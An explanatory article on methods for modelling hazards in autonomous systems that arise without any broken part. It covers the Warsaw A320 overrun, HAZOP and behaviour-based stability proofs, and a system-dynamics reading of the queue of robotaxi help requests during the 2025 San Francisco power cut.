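# Ways of modelling hazardous behaviour in complex autonomous systems

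## Hazards that arise without a broken part

In hazard modelling, safety engineers describe a machine and as much of its surroundings as they can, to find out how it might cause harm before anyone depends on it. For most of the field's history, they have concentrated on parts that break. But an autonomous system, a machine that selects its own actions, such as a drone or a driverless car, can also cause harm when every part works, because of the way its goals, its information, its surroundings and the machines around it combine. Engineers have proposed several quite different kinds of model for finding such cases in advance, but have not agreed on one.

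### The Warsaw overrun

Papers on this subject repeatedly cite the crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. The aircraft landed in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, killing one pilot and one passenger. In the October 2000 discussion paper *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, Harper used the case to argue that a machine can make a correct decision and still end up in a hazardous state.

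According to Harper, the aircraft landed fast, with its wings still producing much lift and its weight unevenly spread over the wheels. Load sensors on the wheels enable the spoilers, panels on the wings that rise after touchdown to slow the aircraft. Because the load was uneven, neither the spoilers nor the wheel brakes came on for much of the landing run. Harper defends this delay because braking on unevenly loaded wheels can pull an aircraft off the side of the runway, which at speed is as bad as running off the end, and because the pilots could still have taken off again. Harper concludes that there was "no flaw in the system design" and that air traffic control was mainly at fault for giving the pilots the wrong wind information.

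Harper wrote this account from internet material and memory, and the official report supports its central fact better than its details. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) found the aircraft serviceable. The spoilers would rise only if the shock-absorbing strut of each main landing gear carried at least 6,300 kilograms, or if the wheels on both sides turned faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forwards, needed both struts compressed. The right gear touched down 770 metres past the start of a 2,800-metre runway. The left gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, and the spoilers and reversers began to work only then. The crew could not override the lock-out.

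Harper's defence of the logic rests on the wheel brakes. The investigators first describe the brakes as depending on wheel speed and not on strut load, but later write that strut compression armed the brakes, spoilers and reversers alike. If the first description is right, the load rule held back the spoilers and reversers but not the brakes, and the danger of uneven braking does little to justify it. The investigators gave the cause of the accident as the crew's decisions, above all continuing a landing that the pilots could still have abandoned, and named the braking design and gaps in the operating manual as contributing factors. They did not put the main blame on the tower. Its wind data were out of date, but the cockpit display showed the tailwind, which was 18 knots at touchdown against a limit of 10. The investigators also asked Airbus to study an emergency override.

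Other accounts went further and faulted the design. *Wondering about Mishaps with Computer-Based Flight Control* (Ladkin, 1996) suggested that requirements specification had failed, and reported that the software safety specialist Peter Mellor saw a plain design fault. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the overrun without naming it and lists it among accidents that came from flawed system designs. Clive Leyman, who had worked on the A320's landing gear, replied to Mellor that no practical design can tolerate every misuse.

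Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, reconstructed the landing from the recorded data and some estimated aerodynamic values. As flown, the aircraft needed about 3,160 metres to stop. Leyman estimated that it would have stopped in 2,745 metres, just inside the runway, if the logic had accepted one main gear plus the nose gear, as on the later A330 and A340, or in 2,700 metres if the crew had instead held the approach to 20 knots above the reference speed. The logic worked at up to 23 knots above normal approach speed and Lufthansa's manual allowed 20, which left three knots for gusts. Leyman thought that margin insufficient, but counted crew, design and weather all as causes.

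The braking devices met their specification, so Harper's general point holds. But the verdict of "no flaw" is wrong, because the specification left almost no margin in weather for which the airline's own manual permitted the extra speed.

### Five terms

The argument over Warsaw is partly about what "hazard" means. Leveson and Thomas define a *hazard* as a system state that leads to harm in bad enough surroundings and that designers want to prevent. An aircraft moving too fast to stop on the remaining runway is in a hazardous state, while the embankment is part of its surroundings. *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter of safety-engineering definitions, points out that without the condition about what designers want to prevent, a definition based on worst-case surroundings would make every routine airline flight a hazard, since any flight could meet a storm.

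A *failure* occurs when a component stops doing what its specification requires. The same chapter also defines failure more loosely, as a system not performing its "required or expected function". By that definition the A320's braking did fail, because the pilots expected it to work. The narrower definition is more useful for separating accidents that begin with a broken part from those that do not. A *deviation* is any departure from the behaviour the designers intended, whether or not anything has failed. One example is spoilers rising nine seconds after the first wheel touches down.

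*Emergent behaviour* is behaviour of a whole system that arises from interactions between its parts and is not written into any of them. The Warsaw accident is an example. Spoilers destroy lift, which puts weight on the wheels, but the logic required weight on the wheels before it would raise the spoilers. The specification does not describe this loop. Leyman estimates that at 149 knots the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes, which left 9.3 tonnes on the landing gear, while the two struts together needed 12.6. Lift therefore kept the spoilers down, which preserved the lift, until the aircraft had slowed enough to break the loop.

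*Assurance* is the planned work that gives justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe. *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, by Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues, explains that civil aviation regulators have split this work into one stage for an aircraft's design and another for its operation. This split matters when the aircraft has no pilot.

### Where the established methods start

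In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists a system's components, writes down the ways each can fail (a switch can stick open or closed), and traces the effect of each failure on neighbouring equipment and then on the whole system, usually rating its severity and likelihood. An FMEA of the A320 would include a strut switch that sticks open and keeps the spoilers down. The spoilers also stayed down at Warsaw, but the switches there were reading correctly, so the natural remedies of a better switch or a second one would not have helped.

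A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as "aircraft cannot slow down after landing", and the analyst works backwards through its possible causes, joining them with AND and OR. If two independent failures have probabilities *p* and *q*, an AND gate gives *pq* and an OR gate gives *p* + *q* − *pq*, so the analyst can calculate the probability of the unwanted event from the failure rates of parts. A branch can also combine conditions in which no part has failed, such as "wet runway AND crosswind AND high speed". But someone has to think of that combination, and multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong answer if the conditions are correlated, as rain and shifting wind are when a storm front passes.

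Functional hazard assessment comes earlier, before anyone has chosen components, and starts from the functions the aircraft must be able to perform. For each function, experts fill in a table with the phases of flight in which it matters, the ways it could go wrong, the effects and the mitigations. The severity they assign determines how rigorous the later checking must be. Mbaye and colleagues point out that a bad table leads engineers to test a system thoroughly against the wrong requirements. They also find that the aviation guidance contains little on how to identify the functions, so the list often varies with the expert who draws it up.

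A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) looks for deviations from what a system's designers intended. The method developed in the chemical industry, and IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) is the current international guide to it. In the procedure that the University of Idaho teaches, the team selects a component, notes what it is meant to do, and combines a parameter such as flow with a guideword such as MORE or NONE to form a possible deviation. The team then looks for causes and consequences, judges whether existing protections are adequate, suggests action, and moves on to the next guideword. In slides from 2011, Leveson grouped HAZOP with FMEA and fault trees as tools that assume component failure. That grouping is too coarse, and the later handbook acknowledges that HAZOP considers deviations. A team that applied LATE to "raise the spoilers" would record the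 Warsaw deviation without assuming a broken part. It might still not think of a one-wheeled touchdown on a flooded runway, because the team has to work out the cause of each deviation itself.

### A robot at the kerb

The methods are easier to compare on a smaller machine, such as a delivery robot that carries parcels along the pavement and must cross a two-lane road with no traffic lights. Suppose it has to travel 6 metres to clear the road, which takes four seconds at its speed of 1.5 metres per second. Cars approach at 50 kilometres per hour, or about 14 metres per second. The robot's planner sends a "go" command to the wheels when it detects a gap in traffic of at least five seconds, which means no car within 70 metres. The designers intend the command to start the robot promptly and to end when the robot reaches the far kerb. The hazard is that the robot is in a traffic lane without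 enough time to clear it before a car arrives.

Three guidewords give three deviations, each of which can occur with nothing broken.

| Guideword | Deviation | A cause with nothing broken | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO | "Go" never comes | Steady traffic leaves no five-second gap | The robot blocks the dropped kerb and a wheelchair user goes round it into the road |
| LATE | "Go" reaches the wheels two seconds after the planner judged the gap | A pedestrian walks past and the robot repeats its obstacle check | The robot is still in the far lane when a car arrives |
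| MORE | "Go" stays in force after the gap has closed | A car turns in from a side street, and the planner checks traffic only before setting off | The robot drives on into the car's path |

In the LATE row, the command to cross comes two seconds late. By then, a car that was 70 metres away has come 28 metres closer, which leaves 42 metres, or three seconds. The robot needs four seconds to cross, so when the car arrives the robot is still in the middle of the far lane, having covered 4.5 metres. The planner's estimate of the gap was correct, and the wheels responded as soon as the command came. The NO row shows that standing still, the obvious default for the robot, is not always safe.

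### What changes when the driver is gone

A worksheet like this is manageable for one command on one road, but it gets harder to fill in as the machine takes over more of a person's work. Harper found that the usual certification argument for large aircraft assumes a human pilot. The argument sets a target of one in a billion per flying hour for each catastrophic failure condition, and it counts only accidents that come from faults inside the aircraft's systems. It treats severe weather and human error separately, which makes sense if a pilot handles everything between the aircraft and the world outside. Mbaye and colleagues describe the same assumption in regulation, where a crew's misreading of bad weather is traditionally treated as human error and a matter of pilot qualification. Without a crew, misreading the weather becomes a design problem. They conclude that hazard assessment must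 now cover disturbances and interactions in which nothing has failed.

A person also settles conflicts between goals, mostly without noticing. A human courier would ask a pedestrian standing at the far kerb to make room. The robot should get out of the road quickly and keep its distance from people, so in the same situation a module that avoids people may stop it in the lane while the module for clearing the road pushes it forward.

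Hazards can also arise from how other agents react to the system. For example, a driver slows down to let the robot cross, the robot waits because a car is near, and the driver gives up and accelerates just as the robot sets off. Leveson and Thomas discuss a 2012 accident in Moscow alongside the A320 overrun. A Tupolev airliner made a soft touchdown in a crosswind, its weight-on-wheels switches did not trip, and the thrust reversers stayed shut. The pilots assumed that the reversers would deploy as usual and called for high engine power to stop sooner. The engines instead drove the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment. An analysis that stopped at "reversers do not deploy" would have left out the crew's response, which was a large part of the cause.

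A system's surroundings also have no clear boundary. The same handbook describes a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the boats' motion triggered the devices, and the ferries could not unload until tow trucks came. Someone filling in the table would probably not have thought to add a row for ferries. Mbaye and colleagues note that designers often lack this kind of information about operations early on, when changing the design is still cheap.

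More guidewords and longer tables help only if analysts can see which combinations matter, and for that they need a model. Approaches differ in what the model represents. Designers of behaviour-based robots would represent the competing behaviours, the modules that each pursue one goal, and look for hazards where two of them compete to control the same wheels. A system dynamics modeller would represent quantities that build up and drain away through feedback and delay, on the view that danger often comes from a feedback loop rather than a single decision. Analysts using Leveson's method, STPA, represent the commands that controllers give and the beliefs they act on, and search for commands that are unsafe in their context. Formal analysts would represent the system as states and transitions, and have a computer search for a path that ends with the robot in the lane and a car three seconds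 away.

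## Modelling a machine as competing behaviours

Designers of behaviour-based systems decide in advance which module controls the wheels when two modules' commands differ. They argue that a safety model should represent these modules and priorities, because a machine causes harm through its actions on its surroundings, and Harper made this argument to safety engineers in 2000. Formal software methods can help developers build exactly what a specification describes, but cannot by themselves show that the specified behaviour is right. Harper also hoped for a model that engineers could use to work out how much disturbance from its surroundings a machine tolerates, with cases like the Warsaw overrun in mind.

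### Modules, layers and switches

Rodney Brooks of MIT introduced the *subsumption architecture* in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). He divided the controller into layers according to what the robot should be able to do, while most robot builders at the time divided it into stages for sensing, mapping, planning, execution and motor control. The bottom layer keeps the robot from touching anything, the next makes it wander, and the one above sends it towards distant places that look reachable. The bottom layer connects sensors to motors, so the robot works as soon as that layer is finished. Brooks debugged it thoroughly and then left it unchanged. A higher layer changes the robot's behaviour by replacing signals inside the layers below, and relies on those layers for everything else.

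Brooks's robot carried a ring of twelve sonars. The bottom layer of its control system treated every nearby object as a source of repulsive force, added up the forces and drove the robot away if the total was large. A separate module sent a halt signal if something was directly ahead. Two people could herd the robot through a doorway.

A *suppression switch* passes on a lower-priority signal unless a higher-priority one is present to replace it. In Brooks's version, each module sent a single message, and a higher-priority module then held the switch for a fixed time. Connell (1988), in *A Behavior-Based Arm Controller*, pointed out that this could lose commands. If the robot finished an action early, a lower-priority module might send its one message while the other module still held the switch, and the robot would never carry it out. Connell made the modules send their commands continuously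 and released the switch as soon as the higher-priority module stopped sending. The revised design used 15 modules on eight small processors to control a robot arm that collected soda cans. Connell's later report, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*, describes a complete can-collecting robot with more than 40 modules on 24 processors.

With such a switch, a module must sometimes produce no output, or nothing below it would ever run. Harper and Winfield, in *A Methodology for Provably Stable Behaviour-based Intelligent Control*, therefore describe a module as a *partial function*, one that has an output for some inputs and none for others. On Connell's arm, the most basic hand module always commands the hand to open. Another commands it to close, but only while something interrupts a light beam between the fingers. A module with even higher priority opens the hand again if the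 fingertips or wrist touch something, which is how the arm puts a can down.

Priorities can cause trouble even when every part works. One module on the arm takes over the hand when the grip force gets too high. Connell had to make it give up control whenever another module commanded a movement that would reduce the force, because otherwise the hand would have stayed stuck open or closed. Brooks reports that the mobile robot sometimes picked a goal on the far side of a wall. It rolled toward the wall and stopped where the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out. A module in a higher layer resolved this by starting a search for a new goal after the robot had been idle for a few seconds.

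Harper and Winfield compared seven behaviour-based designs and chose Connell's as the most suitable for safety-critical work. An analyst can trace a wrong movement back to the module that commanded it, and the separation between modules limits how far a fault spreads. Many modules also need no memory, so simple logic circuits could replace a microprocessor. Harper and Winfield (2006) argue in *Designing intelligent control systems for safety critical applications* that this lower complexity allows a deeper failure analysis. They had only run simulations, so they had not yet confirmed the predicted advantage in hardware.

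### Proving that a module reaches its goal

Their method uses a theory of stability that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov developed in the 1890s. A machine's *state* is everything that matters about it at one moment, such as its position and speed. As the machine moves, its state traces a path. A goal state is *asymptotically stable* if every path that starts close enough to it stays close and ends up there, like a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl. It is *marginally stable* if paths that start close enough stay close but may never arrive, like a marble rolling forever in a bowl without friction. It is *unstable* if some paths leave no matter how close to it they start, like a marble on top of an upturned bowl.

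Lyapunov found a way to prove stability without calculating the paths. The engineer looks for a quantity *V* that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else nearby, like the marble's height. If *V* never rises along any path, the goal is marginally stable. If *V* falls from every state except the goal, the goal is asymptotically stable. Failing to find such a quantity doesn't prove that the goal is unstable, because another choice of *V* might have worked.

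Because of momentum, a robot rolling away from its goal keeps rolling briefly after its motors reverse. If *V* measures distance from the goal, it rises during that time and the theorem does not apply. Control engineers often avoid this problem by including speed in *V*, for example with a form of total energy, which can fall while the distance grows. Harper and Winfield instead allow *V* to rise, provided that its rise slows quickly enough. This condition is natural because actuators apply forces and so control acceleration directly.

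In their second-order theorem, *V* starts at *V*₀ and rises no faster than some maximum rate. As long as it is rising, the rate drops by at least some minimum amount per second, the minimum deceleration. The highest value that *V* can reach is then

*V*max = *V*₀ + (maximum rate)² / (2 × magnitude of the minimum deceleration).

If *V*₀ = 2, the maximum rate is 3 per second and the deceleration is 1.5 per second squared, then *V* is at most 2 + 3*t* − 0.75*t*² after *t* seconds. The rise ends after two seconds, when *V* is at most 2 + 6 − 3 = 5, which matches the formula's 2 + 9/3 = 5. The rise grows with the square of the maximum rate, just as braking distance grows with the square of speed, so doubling the rate to 6 raises the limit from 5 to 14.

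This shows that *V* stays bounded, which is marginal stability. To show that the machine arrives, Harper and Winfield also require the deceleration to apply at the instant when *V* stops rising. Otherwise *V* could stay at its peak.

The theorem also implies that a module needs to produce an output only once *V* stops falling. While *V* is falling, the layers below, or the machine's own motion, are already taking the state towards the goal. Because it has no output for some states, the module is the kind of partial function that a suppression switch requires.

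The module can miss a failure, though, because *V* can keep falling yet level off above zero. Suppose that a robot coasts towards a goal 2 metres away at 1 metre per second, and that friction slows it in proportion to its speed, so that it can travel only 1 metre. *V* falls the whole time, so the module does not act while the robot slows towards a point 1 metre short of the goal. The module would act if the robot stood still there, but the robot never quite stops. The module could avoid this by also acting whenever *V* falls too slowly.

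### From one module to a whole controller

To design a module, Harper and Winfield choose *V* first and derive the module from it:

1. Obtain a model of how the machine moves.
2. Choose the goal state and the region around it in which the module should work.
3. Lay a grid of points over that region.
4. At each point, select the action that decelerates *V* the most.
5. Store the selected actions in a lookup table from states to actions, which they call a motor schema.
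6. Use the formula backwards to find where the module can safely start. If *V* is 5 at the edge of the region and the rates are those of the example above, the module must start from states where *V* is at most 2.

A module that works on its own may fail when combined with others, because a higher-priority module can move the machine far from the lower-priority module's goal while controlling the actuators. Harper and Winfield measure this interference as the share of a module's activity that another module suppresses. On average, this share equals the fraction of time the overriding module is active, so a module active 25% of the time suppresses 25% of the activity of any module it overrides. Interference is therefore smallest when the less active module has the higher priority, a rule they call the Diminishing Activity Principle. They also add protection modules, which take over if the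 machine is about to leave the region in which a task module is stable.

### Whether instability amounts to safety

Harper and Winfield use the same theory to express two requirements. *Liveness* means that the machine achieves its task, which they equate with asymptotic stability around the goal. *Safety* means that it avoids every state known to be hazardous, which they equate with instability around each such state, since an unstable path always leaves the state's neighbourhood.

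The translation of liveness works, but the translation of safety does not. If a state is unstable, some paths that start very close to it move away, but they may come back later, and a path from somewhere else may run straight through. For example, a pendulum balanced upright is unstable, yet a frictionless pendulum with slightly more energy than it needs to reach the top passes close to that state on every turn.

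Hazards also tend to fill a whole region of states. For the delivery robot, this region contains every combination of robot position and approaching car that leaves too little time to clear the lane. A robot that drives slowly through the region leaves the neighbourhood of one hazardous state after another but is in danger throughout. If a hazardous state causes harm at once, proving that the machine would move away from it does not show that the harm is avoided.

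Safety requires instead that a path starting outside the hazardous region never enters it. Harper and Winfield planned, as future work, to develop a theorem of roughly this kind, which would guarantee that the state never comes closer to a hazard than some calculable distance. Harper had earlier pointed to viability theory, a method for finding controllers that reach their goals while avoiding specified hazards, and for working out the limits within which they succeed. He thought it needed too much computation to be a practical design tool at the time.

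### The flight-control experiment

Harper and Winfield tested their method on a simulated Cessna 182, a light aircraft. The controller had to bring it into straight and level flight at 67 metres per second from various starting conditions. One layer controlled velocity, and the layer above it controlled attitude, the angles at which the aircraft points and banks. The velocity modules satisfied Lyapunov's original theorem, so they had an output for every state and were always active, which is why they formed the bottom layer. The main attitude module, Level Out, relied on the second-order theorem and acted only when necessary. Protection modules kept the aircraft within limits that Harper and Winfield had derived from its equations of motion.

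All the attitude paths ended in a small region around level flight. Some first moved away and then turned back, as the second-order theorem allows. None settled exactly on the goal, so the complete system was only marginally stable. Its designers had aimed for asymptotic stability in each module, and they attribute the difference to interference between modules. The velocity paths began smoothly and became very noisy near the goal. Harper and Winfield suggest that modules with an output for every state react to every disturbance, including those that other modules cause.

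The experiment tested only whether the aircraft achieved its task. No step in the design procedure selects actions that lead away from a hazard, so it cannot produce provably safe modules, as Harper and Winfield acknowledge. They also accept that calculations at a finite grid of points do not strictly prove stability between the points, although they expect it to hold where the motion varies smoothly. Their later description of the modules as "proven to be stable" is therefore too strong. The simulated actuators responded instantly, which real ones cannot do, and Harper and Winfield warn that the same tables might not work on a real aircraft.

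### The robot stops in the lane

Suppose the delivery robot has two modules. The "cross" module drives it to the far kerb at 1.5 metres per second. The "avoid obstacle" module has priority and stops the wheels if a person is within 1.5 metres. The robot sets off in a five-second gap in traffic, with a car approaching in the far lane. A pedestrian then stops at the dropped kerb where the robot is heading. Assume that neither the pedestrian nor the driver reacts.

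| Time | Distance the robot has covered | Distance to the car | Module in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m, at the near kerb | 70 m | Cross |
| 2 s | 3 m, at the centre line | 42 m | Cross |
| 3 s | 4.5 m, in the middle of the far lane | 28 m | Avoid obstacle |
| 5 s | 4.5 m, in the middle of the far lane | 0 m | Avoid obstacle |

Each module works as intended. Without the pedestrian, "cross" would have cleared the road a second before the car arrived, and "avoid obstacle" kept the robot from getting too close to a person. Checking stability does not reveal the problem either. If *V* is the squared distance to the far kerb, it stays at 2.25 while the robot stands still, which marginal stability allows. The danger depends on the car's position, which neither module uses.

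An analyst can still find this hazard with a behavioural model by asking what state the machine will be in whenever one module overrides another. Two modules make one pair to check, while Connell's arm has up to 105 pairs and a robot with 40 modules has up to 780. Only pairs that share an actuator matter. The analyst also has to include the car in the model, and the approach does not ensure that.

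The Diminishing Activity Principle would not prevent the accident. "Avoid obstacle" is active less often than "cross", so the principle gives it priority, and that order strands the robot. The principle's proof uses long-run averages, which count a second lost on the pavement the same as one lost in the lane. Reversing the order would make the robot drive at the pedestrian. A protection module could act when time is running out, but it would need a useful action, such as steering round the pedestrian. A module without memory also could not detect that the robot has been standing still for two seconds. Brooks used a timer to solve the similar problem at the wall.

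### Trees, networks and barriers

Robot programmers now widely use *behaviour trees* to switch between modules. The program runs through the tree from left to right many times a second. A *sequence* node moves to its next branch only if the previous one succeeded, while a *fallback* node tries its next branch only if the previous one failed. A module's priority therefore depends on its place in the tree, which also shows the conditions for switching. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) calls some of the claimed advantages of behaviour trees questionable, and notes that the standard book on them contains little about formal proof and verification.

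*Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues, 2026) uses a theorem from earlier research that gives conditions under which a tree completes its task. The controllers are numbered in the order in which the task should progress. If each controller finishes its stage within a fixed time and never lets the machine fall back to an earlier stage, the machine completes the task in finite time, because there are finitely many stages. The stranded delivery robot violates the time condition, so a designer could find the problem by checking that condition.

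But this theorem again concerns liveness. In Rietz and colleagues' warehouse example, safety is a separate condition at the front of the tree: if the robot is not safe from a forklift, the whole tree fails and the robot makes an emergency stop. The same rule would leave the delivery robot standing in the road. Rietz and colleagues also use a function that describes avoidance better than instability does. It measures the closest the machine will come to failure if it acts as well as possible from now on. They apply it to progress through the task, using learned estimates. These estimates improved results in two simulated settings, but the theorem's guarantee does not fully hold for them.

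Dong, Huang and Han (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, prove safety by generating the behaviour tree from the requirements, which can include deadlines such as "once in the road, reach the far kerb within four seconds". Their algorithm finds a set of permitted states from which the robot always has an action that keeps it in the set, whatever the environment does. The tree can choose only those actions, so the robot never reaches a forbidden state.

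The proof assumes that the robot can wait at any location and makes only finitely many moves in a limited time, that the requirements are achievable from the starting state, that the robot always has some action available, and that the environment cannot block it for ever. Dong and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a real quadrotor with six requirements. If their model of the road allowed a pedestrian to occupy the far kerb for several seconds at any moment, the algorithm should find no tree that gets the robot across and meets the requirements, so the designer would discover the conflict before building the robot.

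In *behaviour networks*, several modules can influence an action at once and to different degrees. Wolf (2024), in *Ensuring Safe Autonomy*, considers them exceptionally good at balancing conflicting goals. Wolf describes an off-road vehicle that is climbing a slope when its collision avoidance detects an obstacle and slows it down. The vehicle loses traction, begins to slide and may roll over, so hitting the obstacle might have been the better choice. Blending commands can also be risky. If the delivery robot reached the middle of the far lane and then compromised between stopping and crossing by driving at half speed, it would leave the lane just as the car arrived. Wolf offers no safety proof for behaviour networks and concedes that they lack systematic risk assessment and industrial standards.

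A *control barrier function* represents safety directly, as a quantity *h* that is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary. The controller may use only commands that make *h* level off before it drops below zero, so a machine that starts in a safe state stays in one. For the delivery robot, *h* could be the seconds until the car arrives minus the seconds the robot needs to clear the road. It starts at 5 − 4 = 1 and stays at 1 while the robot drives at full speed, but falls by one for every second the robot stands still. A controller with this function would not allow a long stop in the lane. Dong and colleagues note that control barrier functions can enforce timed requirements but do not divide a mission into separate tasks as a tree does.

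Other recent proofs also work with the set of safe states. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) treats stability as necessary but not sufficient for safety. In this architecture, a decision module switches from a high-performance controller to a more dependable one, much as Harper and Winfield's protection modules take over from task modules. The dependable controller can guarantee stability within a certain region, and the design adds explicit safety limits within that region.

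*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) proves that each machine in a group satisfies its constraints at all times. The proof uses a Lyapunov function that never increases to show that the system converges to a set where the constraints hold, whereas Harper and Winfield wanted to show instability around a hazard. One assumption is that the controller can always solve for a command that corrects all the constraints together. A robot that controls only its forward speed cannot find such a command when it is both too close to a pedestrian and short of time before a car arrives.

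*Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems* (2026) comes closest to the explicit limit on disturbances that Harper wanted in 2000. It proves that the safety functions of several interacting systems stay above fixed bounds as long as disturbances are limited. One condition is that the strength of the control response, multiplied by a safety margin, must exceed four times the largest disturbance. Wheel slip or a gust of wind could count as a limited disturbance in this calculation. A pedestrian standing on the only dropped kerb is harder to include, because the pedestrian blocks the robot's destination without pushing it off course.

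## Modelling feedback, delay and accumulation with system dynamics

A behavioural model follows one machine for a few seconds, but problems can also build up across a fleet over an afternoon. For example, a company's several hundred delivery robots can send help requests faster than its staff can answer them. Jay Forrester developed *system dynamics* at MIT in the 1950s to simulate problems of this kind, at first in factories.

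In safety engineering, Dulac, Owens and colleagues argue in *A Hybrid Approach to the Creation of Dynamic Risk Management Models* that many hazards form gradually in this way. A static diagram of who controls what can reveal that a feedback channel is missing, but not that an existing one will fall an hour behind.

### Loops, stocks and flows

Modellers usually begin with a *causal loop diagram*, in which arrows connect causes to effects. A plus sign on an arrow means that increasing the cause makes the effect greater than it would otherwise have been, and a minus sign means that it makes the effect smaller. A chain of arrows that returns to its starting point forms a loop. The loop is *reinforcing*, and amplifies any change, if it has no minus signs or an even number of them, and *balancing*, and works against the change, if it has an odd number.

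Robots waiting for help may block the pavement, so that other robots get stuck and ask for help too. This loop has no minus signs, so it is reinforcing. Managers may respond to a long queue by calling in more staff, who shorten it. That loop has one minus sign, so it is balancing. But the extra staff may take an hour to arrive, and the diagram does not show how much the queue grows in that hour.

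To calculate that, the modeller needs stocks and flows. A *stock* is an amount that exists at one moment, such as the number of requests waiting. A *flow* is a rate at which a stock fills or drains. If *B* is the backlog, *a* the number of requests arriving per hour and *s* the number that staff answer per hour, then

d*B*/d*t* = *a* − *s*.

The backlog grows as long as *a* is larger than *s*, even if *a* is already falling. The backlog therefore peaks some time after the worst of the disturbance.

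A large model has too many interacting loops to solve with algebra, so a computer moves through time in small steps. At each step it works out the flows from the current stocks, multiplies them by the length of the step, and adds the result to the stocks:

*B*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *B*(*t*) + Δ*t* × (*a* − *s*).

This is Euler's method, the simplest of several. It treats the flows as constant during each step, which causes a small error, so modellers shorten the step until the results stop changing noticeably.

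### One bad hour and five hours of waiting

Suppose delivery robots ask remote staff for help whenever they cannot judge a crossing, and wait at the kerb for the answer. Staff can clear 150 requests an hour, and 120 arrive. Then a street festival raises arrivals to 300 for one hour, which creates a backlog of 150. When arrivals return to normal, staff can clear only 30 more requests an hour than arrive, so the backlog takes five hours to clear.

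Nothing has failed, since the robots send requests when they should and the staff work at their usual speed. Over the six hours, 900 requests arrive and staff can answer 900, so averages would show no shortage. Yet a robot that sends a request at the worst moment waits an hour, and up to 150 robots may be blocking dropped kerbs at once, which can force wheelchair users into the road. Spare capacity has a large effect on recovery. If staff could clear 180 requests an hour, 20% more, the backlog would peak at 120 and disappear in two hours.

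The reinforcing loop can make the delay much worse. Suppose that each waiting robot causes *k* extra requests an hour by getting in the way of others. After the disturbance, the backlog *B* changes at a rate of 120 + *kB* − 150, or *kB* − 30, so it shrinks only if it is below 30/*k*.

| Extra requests caused by each waiting robot | Backlog after 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 4 hours | After 6 hours |
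|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| One every ten hours (*k* = 0.1) | 158 | 143 | 108 | 65 |
| One every five hours (*k* = 0.2) | 166 | 170 | 179 | 194 |

With *k* = 0.1, the queue takes seven and a half hours to clear instead of five. With *k* = 0.2, the tipping point is a backlog of 150, which the queue passes about five minutes before the disturbance ends. The queue then keeps growing until the company intervenes or runs out of robots. The value of 166 comes from the exact solution of the equation. Euler's method gives 162 with 15-minute steps and 165.7 with one-minute steps.

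### The San Francisco power cut

A real fleet had a similar problem on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark, and many robotaxis belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, stopped at junctions or in the middle of them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but so many requests came at once that they created a backlog, and the slow answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

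Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state regulator that lights began to go out at around noon. At about 5 pm requests rose well above their usual level, and some cars stood at junctions until staff answered. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo warns that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

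Most reports of robotaxi trouble came between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension, according to city records in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A stock would behave this way, because suspending the service stops new trips but does not remove the cars already on the street. The timing is weak evidence, though, since people may report a problem long after it starts. SFMTA also cautions that the effects of stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

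The backlog does not explain every obstruction. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm found a Waymo car in their way, more than two hours before requests surged. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, which could have left cars waiting even if staff had been free.

A second queue formed on Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. A stopped robotaxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which may have created a reinforcing loop. The number of extra requests this caused, *k* in the robot example, is not public.

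According to Axios, the Waymo attorney Allison Drutchas told a federal safety forum that the company's usual safety redundancy had been counterproductive that day. Asking a person is the cautious choice for one car at a dark junction, but every request adds to a queue that the whole fleet shares. An analyst who checked the cars one at a time would therefore approve a rule that fails when hundreds of them follow it at once. By February 2026, according to Waymo (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

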